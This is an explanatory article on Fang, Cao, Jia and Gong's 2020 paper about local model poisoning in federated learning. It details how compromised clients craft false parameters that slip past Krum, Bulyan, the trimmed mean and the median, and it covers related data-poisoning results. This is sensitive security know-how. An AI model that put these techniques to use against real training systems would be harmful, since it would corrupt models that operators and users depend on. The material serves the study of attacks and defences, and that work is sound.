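# Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning (Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2020)

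## Federated learning and aggregation rules built to tolerate bad clients

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* is a paper by Minghong Fang of Iowa State University and Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong of Duke University, posted online in November 2019 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. It is about federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls a minority of the participants can badly damage the shared model by sending false parameters, even when the server combines the contributions with rules that other researchers had designed to withstand bad participants and backed with mathematical guarantees.

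Companies use federated learning where the data are private. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, list next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalization of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. The participants are called clients, and the machine that coordinates them is the server. Training runs in rounds of three steps. The server sends the parameters of the current global model to the clients. Each client starts from those parameters, improves them on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (small steps that reduce the error on random batches of examples), and sends the result back as its local model. The server then computes the next global model from the local models:

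$$\mathbf{w} = \mathcal{A}(\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2, \dots, \mathbf{w}_m)$$

Here $m$ is the number of clients, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the list of parameters that client $i$ sends, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. In large systems, the server may pick only some of the clients in each round. The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a local model came from honest training.

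### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model during its training. An untargeted attack aims to make the model err on test inputs in general, until it is unusable. A company might do this to a competitor's system. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it.

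Attacks also differ in what the attacker tampers with. Data poisoning alters the training examples on the compromised clients, which then train on them in the normal way. In label flipping, a simple version, the attacker relabels every 0 in a set of handwritten digits as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. In local model poisoning, the attacker alters the model parameters directly before they go to the server. This gives the attacker more freedom, since they can send any model that training on bad data could produce, as well as models that it could not.

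Fang and colleagues study untargeted local model poisoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, most attacks on the parameters are untargeted and most attacks on the data are targeted, but both have exceptions. Label flipping, an attack on the data, can be untargeted, and *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes a targeted attack on the parameters.

### The aggregation rules

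The obvious aggregation rule is the mean, which averages each parameter over all $m$ local models. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one bad client can make any such average equal any vector it chooses. To obtain the result $U$, the client sends $mU$ minus the sum of the other clients' models. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" machine is one that may behave in any way, through fault or malice. An aggregation rule is Byzantine-robust if it has a proved bound on error, or a proof of convergence, when a limited number of clients are Byzantine. Below, $c$ is the number of clients the attacker controls.

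Blanchard and colleagues proposed the rule they named Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Their starting point was to choose the local model closest to all the others. That fails against two colluding clients. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the vectors far away, and its partner sends a vector at that average, which is by definition the point with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. The remedy is to ignore remote models when measuring closeness. For each local model $\mathbf{w}_i$, the server finds the $m-c-2$ other models nearest to it in Euclidean distance and adds up the squared distances:

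$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those nearest models. The local model with the lowest score becomes the global model, and ties go to the client with the lowest identifying number. The count $m-c-2$ matters to the proof. It leaves out $c+1$ of the other models, and at least one of those must be honest, so no bad model among an honest client's neighbours can be farther from it than some honest model is. Krum requires $2c+2 < m$.

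Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the $m$ values it has received for parameter $j$, discards the $\beta$ largest and the $\beta$ smallest, and averages what is left:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{m-2\beta} \sum_{i=\beta+1}^{m-\beta} w_{(i)j}$$

where $w_{(i)j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The server must set $\beta$ to at least $c$ and to less than $m/2$. For the median, it takes the middle value for each parameter, or the average of the two middle values when $m$ is even. The median needs an honest majority, but the server does not have to know $c$. With either rule the new global model may be a patchwork that no single client sent, whereas Krum always returns one client's model whole.

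Suppose a model has a single parameter, whose value was 0 after the last round. If all five clients were honest, they would send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, but the client holding 1.1 sends −1000 instead.

| Rule | All five honest | One sends −1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | −199.12 |
| Trimmed mean ($\beta = 1$) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum ($c = 1$) | 1.1 | 1.0 |

For the trimmed mean, the server drops −1000 and 1.4 and averages 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Krum scores each value against its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.2 tie at 0.08, while 0.8 and 1.4 score 0.20 and −1000 scores about two million. Krum picks 1.0 if the honest clients are numbered in increasing order of value. All three robust rules keep the result inside the honest range. The trimmed mean and the median would also give 1.0 for any other malicious value below 0.8.

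### Krum's weakness and Bulyan

Krum looks as safe as the median when a model has one parameter, but not when it has many. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that an attacker can still harm a model with many parameters even when training is proven to converge. Krum compares models by Euclidean distance, which combines the differences in all their parameters into one number. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and two honest clients typically disagree by 0.01 on each. The distance between their models is then 1. An attacker can copy an honest model and move just one parameter by 1, a hundred times the normal disagreement, and the forged model will be no farther from the original than another honest model would be. El Mhamdi and colleagues built a simple attack that exploits this weakness and found it highly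 effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images.

Bulyan, the repair by El Mhamdi and colleagues, combines Krum with a form of trimming. The server runs Krum repeatedly, each time setting the chosen model aside, until it has $\theta$ models, where $\theta$ is at most $m-2c$. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $\gamma$ values closest to the median of the selected models, with $\gamma$ at most $\theta-2c$. Krum may select a model with an extreme value for one parameter, but the trimming removes that value because it is far from the median. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this cuts the attacker's leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

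Bulyan has a stricter limit on bad clients, $c \le (m-3)/4$, which ensures among other things that honest models form a majority of those selected. It therefore needs at least seven clients to tolerate one bad one and cannot protect the group of five above. With seven, the server selects five models and averages three values for each parameter. With 100 clients, the limits are 24 compromised clients for Bulyan, 48 for Krum, and 49 for the trimmed mean and the median. Bulyan is also slow, because it runs Krum repeatedly and each run compares all pairs of models.

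Fang and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of attacks on Byzantine-robust federated learning. The word "systematic" is fair, but their statement that earlier studies had shown local model poisoning only against the plain mean is not quite right. Besides El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack, the targeted attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* had already beaten Krum. In a test with ten clients, the server picked the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Nine months before Fang and colleagues posted their paper, the untargeted attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) also got past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, using small, carefully chosen changes to the parameters. Fang and colleagues' contribution was to treat the choice of false parameters as an optimization problem, fitted to the server's particular aggregation rule.

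### What the guarantees promise

The proofs for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median concern gradients, the directions in which each client would adjust the parameters, while Fang and colleagues work with local models. This makes no difference for these rules if each client takes one step from the same global model, because each local model is then the client's gradient rescaled and shifted by the same amounts for every client.

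Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data independently from one distribution, so that each sends an independent estimate of the true gradient $g$ that is right on average. Write $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ for the typical distance between such an estimate and $g$. Their guarantee holds when

$$\eta(m,c)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(m,c) = \sqrt{2\left(m-c+\frac{c(m-c-2)+c^2(m-c-1)}{m-2c-2}\right)}$$

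Under this condition, the vector chosen by the server points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so training makes progress. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, $\eta$ is about 36, so the true gradient must be about 36 times as long as the typical error in one honest estimate. Larger batches of data reduce that error, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues accept this and interpret their convergence theorem, which also needs technical conditions on the objective and the step sizes, as a guarantee that training will reach a region where the objective is almost flat. Inside that region, bad clients can bias the server's choice with vectors that are hard to tell apart from noisy honest estimates.

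Later work has refined the theory of Krum without changing it much. Robustness is now usually measured by the worst-case squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest models, divided by the variance of those models. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that this ratio never exceeds $6(1+\frac{c}{m-2c})$ for a slightly adapted Krum, which is 8 when 20 of 100 clients are bad. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, lowered this bound to about 7.8 and constructed a case in which the ratio reaches about 1.6; no rule can guarantee less than 0.33. They also gave the first robustness proof for the version of MultiKrum in which the server averages several of the lowest-scoring models. Practitioners tend to prefer this rule, and Blanchard and colleagues had left its robustness an open question. These bounds do not require clients to have similar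 data, but the error they allow grows with the disagreement among honest clients, so the guarantees weaken as the data differ more.

For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones:

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{c}{m\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples on each client, assumed equal for all, and $c/m$ is the fraction of clients that are compromised. The term $1/\sqrt{mn}$ is the sampling error from $mn$ examples, which would remain if every client were honest. The term $c/(m\sqrt{n})$ is the error added by the compromised clients, and it is the larger term when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{m}$, or 10 clients in 100. The $\tilde{O}$ notation omits constant and logarithmic factors. The result applies to strongly convex objectives, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point,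 and assumes that $\beta$ is a fixed multiple of $c$ and that extreme gradient values are rare. Yin and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can do better on such objectives, apart from the omitted factors, which is what "order-optimal" means. The median has an extra error term of $1/n$, so it is order-optimal only when each client holds at least roughly as many examples as there are clients. Neural networks are not strongly convex, and for them the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

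The $\tilde{O}$ notation hides the number of parameters, $d$, among other things. In the full theorem for the trimmed mean, the bound grows in proportion to $d$. According to a comparison in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the trimmed mean and the median both fall short of the best possible rate by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in the worst case, or 100 for a model of 10,000 parameters. The median's theorem also requires $c/m$ plus a term that in practice exceeds $\sqrt{d/m}$ to stay below one half. With 100 clients, any model of more than 25 parameters breaks this condition, so the theorem, taken literally, does not apply to the models that people actually train this way.

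*A Little Is Enough* describes all the defences of the time as assuming identically distributed data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) rejects this assumption as false for federated learning, where each phone holds a different person's messages.

The robust rules did well in early experiments, but the attacks were crude and weren't designed to do the most damage each rule would let through. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with 40 clients and flipped the labels on 5% of them. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the mean, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. In other tests of the period, bad clients sent random or negated parameters.

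An attack can do this without contradicting any of the theorems. Fang and colleagues point out that $\tilde{O}(1/\sqrt{n})$ and $\tilde{O}(100/\sqrt{n})$ are the same bound, but a hundredfold increase in error can make a working classifier useless.

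## How the attack crafts false local models

### What the attacker controls and knows

Fang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls fewer than half of the clients ($c$ of $m$). The attacker may have hijacked real devices or registered fake ones, and can send the server any parameters from these clients in every round. The server and the other clients behave honestly.

The attacker always knows the compromised clients' data and the local models those clients would have sent without the attack. With full knowledge, the attacker also sees every other client's data and local model before deciding what to send. Fang and colleagues concede that this is rarely realistic when the data are spread over many devices, and they use it to estimate the most damage the attack could do. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only the compromised clients' data and local models.

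The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, for instance because the operator has published it to win users' trust. An attacker who doesn't know the rule picks one, crafts false models against it, and hopes they also work against the real one. The paper also assumes that the server knows $c$ exactly and sets up Krum and the trimmed mean to match, which gives it an advantage over a real operator, who would have to guess.

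### Pushing parameters backwards

Number the clients so that the compromised ones come first. In each round, the attacker replaces their honest models $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_c$ with false ones $\mathbf{w}'_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}'_c$. Choosing these is an optimization problem, in which the attacker maximizes

$$\mathbf{s}^T(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}')$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the global model the server would have computed without the attack, and $\mathbf{w}'$ is the one it computes from the $c$ false models and the $m-c$ honest ones. The vector $\mathbf{s}$ has one entry for each of the $d$ parameters. The entry $s_j$ is $1$ if parameter $j$ would have risen in this round without the attack, and $-1$ if it would have fallen. The product $\mathbf{s}^T(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}')$ is the sum of $s_j(w_j-w'_j)$ over all parameters, and each term grows as the attacker moves that parameter further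 against the direction it would have taken. Fang and colleagues call maximizing this sum the directed deviation goal.

Fang et al. first tried a simpler goal, moving the global model as far as possible in any direction. They maximized the sum of the absolute differences between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ and ignored $\mathbf{s}$. They compared the two goals on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The attacker had full knowledge and controlled 20 of 100 clients. The figures are error rates.

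| Rule | No attack | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The undirected attack did no harm against the trimmed mean and the median. It pushes each parameter up or down, whichever gives the larger shift. That direction depends on how the honest values happen to be scattered, so a push may help training as easily as hinder it, and can undo the push from the round before. Krum seems to be an exception because the undirected attack on it subtracts the same number from every parameter in every round. Those pushes all go the same way, so they add up even though they don't depend on $\mathbf{s}$.

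Accumulation across rounds matters because a robust rule limits how far the attacker can move the model in any one round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the same mechanism in other attacks of the period. The attacker hides a small bias within the normal noise of honest gradients, where the server cannot detect it, and repeats it round after round.

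Directed deviation is only partly consistent over time, because the attacker recomputes $\mathbf{s}$ in each round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often the attack reverses its push. They trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean and one fake client for every five genuine ones. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the push changed sign on about 10% of the parameters from one round to the next, and the error rate was high. In the last 1,500 or so, it changed sign on more than 40%, close to the 50% expected from random signs, and the global model was accurate by the end.

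### The attack on Krum

Krum returns one client's model unchanged, so the attacker tries to make it return a false one. Trying every possible set of $c$ false models is impractical because each model has thousands of parameters and Krum's choice can switch abruptly from one client to another. Fang and colleagues therefore make two approximations.

They restrict the false model to a single line, which starts from $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$, the model that the server sent out at the beginning of the round:

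$$\mathbf{w}'_1=\mathbf{w}_{Re}-\lambda\mathbf{s}$$

Every parameter moves by the same positive amount $\lambda$, in the opposite direction to honest training. The objective then equals a constant plus $\lambda d$, so the attacker only has to find the largest $\lambda$ for which Krum still selects $\mathbf{w}'_1$. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from $\mathbf{w}$, the model Krum would have chosen, but this worked less well.

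The second approximation is that the other $c-1$ compromised clients send almost the same model as the first, $\mathbf{w}'_1$, to support it. Krum scores a model by its distances to its $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours. For $\mathbf{w}'_1$, $c-1$ of these neighbours are the supporting models, at a distance of almost zero, so only $m-2c-1$ honest models add much to its score. The attacker treats the supporting models as exact copies while solving for $\lambda$, then draws each at random from within a small distance of $\mathbf{w}'_1$ (0.01 by default), since identical models would be easy to spot.

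To find $\lambda$, the attacker starts from an upper limit that Fang and colleagues derive:

$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{(m-2c-1)\,d}\,\min_i \sum_{l\in\Gamma_i} D^2(\mathbf{w}_l,\mathbf{w}_i)}+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\max_i D(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_{Re})$$

$D$ is Euclidean distance, $i$ ranges over the honest clients, and $\Gamma_i$ is the set of the $m-c-2$ honest models nearest to $\mathbf{w}_i$. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. The false model is $\sqrt d\,\lambda$ from $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$, so its distance from any honest model is at least $\sqrt d\,\lambda$ minus that model's distance from $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$. If $\lambda$ is above the limit, the false model's distances from honest models alone give it a worse score than the best honest model.

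The attacker tests whether Krum would select the false model at this limit. If not, they halve $\lambda$ and test again, until Krum selects the model or $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001. Fang and colleagues call this a binary search, but the attacker never tries a larger $\lambda$ after a success. The search can therefore stop at little more than half the largest $\lambda$ that would have worked. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published stronger attacks, which showed that more damage was possible.

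An idealized case shows how much room Krum leaves. It is an illustration and not one of the experiments. Take 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and suppose that each honest client moves its model a distance $r$ from $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$, in directions perpendicular to one another and to $\mathbf{s}$. (The model that Krum would have chosen cannot really be perpendicular to $\mathbf{s}$, whose signs come from it. But it lies farther from the false model than the others do, so Krum leaves it out of the false model's score.) Two honest models are then $\sqrt2\,r$ apart, and an honest model's score is the sum of 78 squared distances of $2r^2$. If the false model steps back a distance $x=\sqrt d\,\lambda$, its squared distance from each honest model is $r^2+x^2$, and only 59 of these count. Krum selects it as long as

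$$59(r^2+x^2)\le 78\cdot 2r^2$$

which holds up to $x\approx1.28r$. The attacker can take a backward step longer than any honest client's forward step. A false model without supporters could go back only as far as $r$.

When honest updates are mostly noise, the honest models scatter in all directions around $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$ and lie farther from one another than from $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$. An attacker's model close to $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$ therefore scores well even before the supporters are added, and even if it is on the wrong side.

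The halving search uses only about half of this room. It starts at the upper limit, $x\approx2.63r$, which Krum rejects. Krum also narrowly rejects half that value, $1.31r$, so the search stops at about $0.66r$.

With partial knowledge, the attacker can compute neither $\mathbf{s}$ nor Krum's choice. To estimate the signs, they average the $c$ honest models from the compromised clients and compare each parameter of the average with $\mathbf{w}_{Re}$. They then search for $\lambda$ as before, but run Krum on only the false model and those $c$ honest ones. If no value works, they add copies of the false model one at a time, repeating the search until Krum selects it. Fang and colleagues also use the Krum attack against Bulyan, which runs Krum as its first stage.

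### The attack on the trimmed mean and the median

The attack on the trimmed mean needs no search. If parameter $j$ would rise without the attack, all $c$ compromised clients send values below the lowest honest value. If it would fall, they send values above the highest. With full knowledge, this solves the optimization problem exactly. Lowering one input can never raise a trimmed mean, so an attacker who wants to lower the parameter does best by putting all $c$ values at the bottom. Lowering them further changes nothing, because the server discards them. The server also discards the $c$ highest honest values, so when $\beta=c$ it averages the lowest $m-2c$ honest values. The same reasoning applies to the median, and Fang and colleagues use the same attack on it.

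In the earlier example, the five clients' honest values were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the parameter was about to rise from 0 to 1.1. The attacker controls the client that held 1.1 and now sends 0.7 instead of −1000. The trimmed mean and the median are both 1.0, as they were with −1000, but 0.7 doesn't stand out because it is only 0.1 below an honest value. Fang and colleagues keep their false values similarly plausible by drawing them at random from between half the lowest honest value and the lowest honest value, here 0.4 to 0.8. When the values are negative, or the false values need to be above the honest ones, they adjust the interval so that it stays outside the honest range.

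A shift from 1.1 to 1.0 only slows training. The size of the shift depends on how much the honest clients' values differ. If all the honest values were 1.1, the result would be 1.1 whatever the attacker sent. If they were spread twenty times as widely around 1.1, the four values would be −4.9, −0.9, 3.1 and 7.1. A false value below −4.9 would then bring both the trimmed mean and the median to −0.9, and the parameter would move backwards.

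Suppose that a larger system has 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and that the honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The server then averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values, which shifts the trimmed mean by about $0.42\sigma$. The median becomes the average of the 30th and 31st lowest honest values, a shift of about $0.32\sigma$. The trimmed mean moves the wrong way on every parameter whose average honest change is smaller than $0.42\sigma$. Such small changes are common when each client trains on a small batch of examples.

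With partial knowledge, the attacker has to estimate the largest and smallest honest values of each parameter. They compute the parameter's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across the compromised clients' honest models, and estimate the sign of its change as in the attack on Krum. They then draw false values from the interval $[\mu_j+3\sigma_j, \mu_j+4\sigma_j]$ if they expect parameter $j$ to fall, and from $[\mu_j-4\sigma_j, \mu_j-3\sigma_j]$ if they expect it to rise.

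These intervals usually lie outside the range of honest values. A normally distributed value is below $\mu_j+3\sigma_j$ with probability 0.99865, so 80 independent honest values are all below it with probability $0.99865^{80}$, or 0.898. At $\mu_j+4\sigma_j$, the probability is 0.9975, which Fang and colleagues report as 0.998. The calculation assumes that the compromised clients' mean and standard deviation match the other clients'. This assumption is less likely to be true when clients hold different kinds of data.

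The signs are harder to get right. When Fang and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the partial-knowledge attacker guessed 72% of the signs correctly with 50 clients and 76% with 100. For the rest, the attack pushed parameters in the direction they were already going.

### Why the proved bounds still hold

Fang and colleagues say that the asymptotic error bounds still hold under their attack, since those bounds cover any behaviour by the compromised clients. That is true wherever the theorems apply, but the bounds there are often too loose to protect accuracy, and the theorems provide no guarantee in other settings.

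Take the constants first. Spread the 60,000 training images of MNIST over 100 clients, so that each holds 600, and let 20 clients be compromised. The bound for the trimmed mean, written in $\tilde O$ notation, is then

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{600}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx0.012$$

This small figure omits the factor of $d$ that the notation hides. For logistic regression on these images, $d$ is 7,850, which brings the bound to about 96. Further factors for the noise in the gradients, the fraction of values trimmed and the shape of the objective may raise or lower the figure. The number of parameters also affects how far the attack moves the model. A small shift of $0.42\sigma$ in each of the 7,850 parameters moves it a Euclidean distance of about $38\sigma$.

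Even a tight bound on that distance would not guarantee a small change in the classifier's error rate on test images, as Xie and colleagues point out. The error rate also depends on the direction in which the parameters move, which the attacker chooses.

Convexity is the next premise. On a strongly convex objective, the bound of Yin and colleagues is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it loosens as the bowl gets flatter. Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, as Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median all do, can be left with an error of at least the order of

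$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training goes on. Here $\delta$ is the fraction of bad clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ is the curvature. For neural networks, the small gradient that Yin and colleagues guarantee need occur in only one round of training. That may not be the last round, and the model may not be accurate when it happens.

Much of the theory also concerns error on the training data, although the attacker wants errors on new inputs. The bounds of Yin and colleagues are an exception. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between training error and error on new inputs, for convex objectives and a more recent aggregation rule. It proves that clients who send arbitrary messages can widen this gap more than clients who only corrupt their data when a third or more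 of the clients are bad. It does not prove a difference when fewer are bad.

The most important premise for the attack is that honest clients resemble one another. When their data differ, the aggregation rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose that just over half the clients send $1$ and the rest send $-1$. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return $1$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same problem when training with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, accuracy was 98.8% with the mean, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. When their data were similar, all three reached about 98% or more.

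Noise has the same effect as differences in data. In the idealized attack on Krum, the average honest update is about $0.11r$ long, while a single honest update differs from it by about $r$. The guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues requires the average to be at least 36 times as long as that difference, so it does not apply.

Newer bounds do apply, because they allow for any amount of disagreement. Bareilles and colleagues show that Krum's squared error is at most about 7.8 times the variance of the honest models. In the idealized case, this ratio is 1 for any honest model. For the false model, it is 1.68 at the largest step that Krum would select and 0.45 at the step where the search stops, which is the one the attacker uses. By this measure, the false model that the attacker sends is a better estimate of the honest average than any honest client's model, even though it moves every parameter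 the wrong way.

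## What the experiments found, and whether their assumptions hold in practice

### Error rates under attack

Fang and colleagues tested their attacks on four datasets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) each have 60,000 training images in ten classes. CH-MNIST has 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes, and Breast Cancer Wisconsin has 569 patient records with 30 measurements each. The researchers trained neural networks on all four datasets and also logistic regression on MNIST. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients. All 100 took part in every round, and each honest client took one gradient step per round. The error rates are averages over 50 runs.

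To make the clients' data differ, Fang and colleagues split the clients evenly into as many groups as there are classes. An example with label $l$ goes to group $l$ with probability $p$, and otherwise to another group. With ten classes, each client gets about the same mix of classes at $p=0.1$ and only one class at $p=1$. The default is $p=0.5$, so about 300 of a client's 600 MNIST images show the same digit.

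These are the error rates for the neural networks on the two larger sets:

| Data | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | Median | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

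The attack on Krum left the Fashion-MNIST model no better than random guessing, which has an error rate of 0.90 with ten equally common classes. Fang and colleagues suspect that Krum does worst because it relies on a single client's model. Bulyan, which adds trimming to Krum, did better but still failed. With logistic regression on MNIST under partial knowledge, the attack raised Bulyan's error rate from 0.14 to 0.36, while Krum's reached 0.72.

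The trimmed mean and the median did much worse on the tissue images. Partial-knowledge attacks raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.17 to 0.69 and the median's from 0.17 to 0.57. Fang and colleagues note that these images have more pixels. The cause is unclear, though, because the tissue experiment also used a different network and gave each client only about 40 training images.

Simpler attacks usually had little effect. When the compromised clients sent random values resembling honest ones, the error rate on MNIST rose by at most 0.01. Label flipping was also weak in most tests, although it raised the trimmed mean's error rate on the tissue images from 0.17 to 0.37.

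The robust rules also increase the error rate when nobody attacks. Krum's error rate was 0.11 on MNIST and 0.29 on the tissue images, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 for the plain mean.

### What strengthens or weakens the attacks

The attacks became effective once the attacker controlled more than about 10–15% of the clients. Above that, the error rate generally rose with the attacker's share. It also rose as the clients' data became less alike, except under Krum, where it fluctuated.

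When clients take several gradient steps before reporting, their models are more accurate and more alike, which limits how far an attacker can shift the global model. Fang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, median aggregation and a partial-knowledge attacker. Extra steps lowered the error rate with and without the attack, but even with ten steps the attack raised it by more than 30% of its original value. More steps also require more computation, which matters on phones.

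The server could also keep the best global model from any round instead of the last one. On MNIST, under the partial-knowledge attack on the median, this cut the neural network's error rate from 0.28 to 0.11. It helped little with Krum, where the error rate was still 0.69. Fang and colleagues gave the server an advantage by letting it pick the model with the lowest error on the test images, which a real operator would not have.

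An attack loses most of its effect if the attacker guesses the wrong aggregation rule. With logistic regression on MNIST, false models built against Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the median's from 0.13 to 0.18. Those built against the trimmed mean raised the median's error rate to 0.20 but did not raise Krum's. Fang and colleagues say that the Krum attack transfers well, but it does much less damage than an attack built for the right rule.

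### Could poisoned data do the same damage?

Fang and colleagues also compared their attacks with back-gradient optimization, then the leading untargeted data poisoning attack on multiclass classifiers. It searches for training examples that most harm the model trained on them. The method is so slow that they limited the comparison to logistic regression on 6,000 MNIST images. They generated 240 poisoned examples in ten days on one GPU.

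When one machine trained on all the data, these examples raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.16. In federated learning, they raised it by at most 0.02 under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, whether the attacker put them all on one compromised client or spread them over 20. In the same test, local model poisoning with partial knowledge raised the error rate from 0.12 to 0.27 under the trimmed mean and from 0.23 to 0.85 under Krum.

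This shows that one computationally demanding method failed, but data poisoning in general may be stronger than this result suggests. The 240 examples equalled only 4% of the training data, although the attacker controlled 20% of the clients. The attacker also prepared these examples once, before training, whereas the attack that sent false models made new ones in every round.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that poisoning training data can be as powerful as sending false gradients. They study personalized federated learning, in which each user has their own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. If an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed value, then some set of training data can also bring the model as close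 to that target as the attacker likes.

The proof has two steps. First, a fixed false local model can have the same effect as the false gradients. Second, the attacker labels many examples with that model, and ordinary training on them reproduces the model.

In a demonstration on MNIST with a linear classifier, the attacker aimed for a model that classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack was effective with 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones. That test used the squared distance between models as the penalty, which makes the global model an average of the users' models. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when the penalty was the unsquared distance, which behaves more like a median.

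The theorem requires convex objectives and puts no limit on how much data the attacker needs. It also requires that training reach a user's preferred model if that user supplies enough honest data. Neural networks generally fail this condition because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so there is no single set of parameters to recover. The theorem does not directly cover Fang and colleagues' attack, which has no fixed target and keeps changing direction.

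For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let the attacker make new poisoned images in every round by working out a harmful gradient and then searching for images that produce one close to it. On CIFAR-10, with plain averaging, training collapsed in three of four runs when only 1% of the examples were poisoned. Sending false gradients directly was more reliable, reducing accuracy to the level of random guessing at the same 1%. It also did so when the learner used Adam, a common training method that rescales each step. With Adam, the poisoned images only slowed training.

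Data poisoning is therefore more dangerous than it appeared in the test with 240 examples, but this version requires the attacker to see the current model in every round. A client with this access can often alter the parameters too.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues object that attacks like these assume far too many compromised clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google Research. The leading attacks assume that up to 25% of clients are compromised. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million devices. Buying that many cheap phones at $25 each, the researchers' estimate, would cost over $6 billion.

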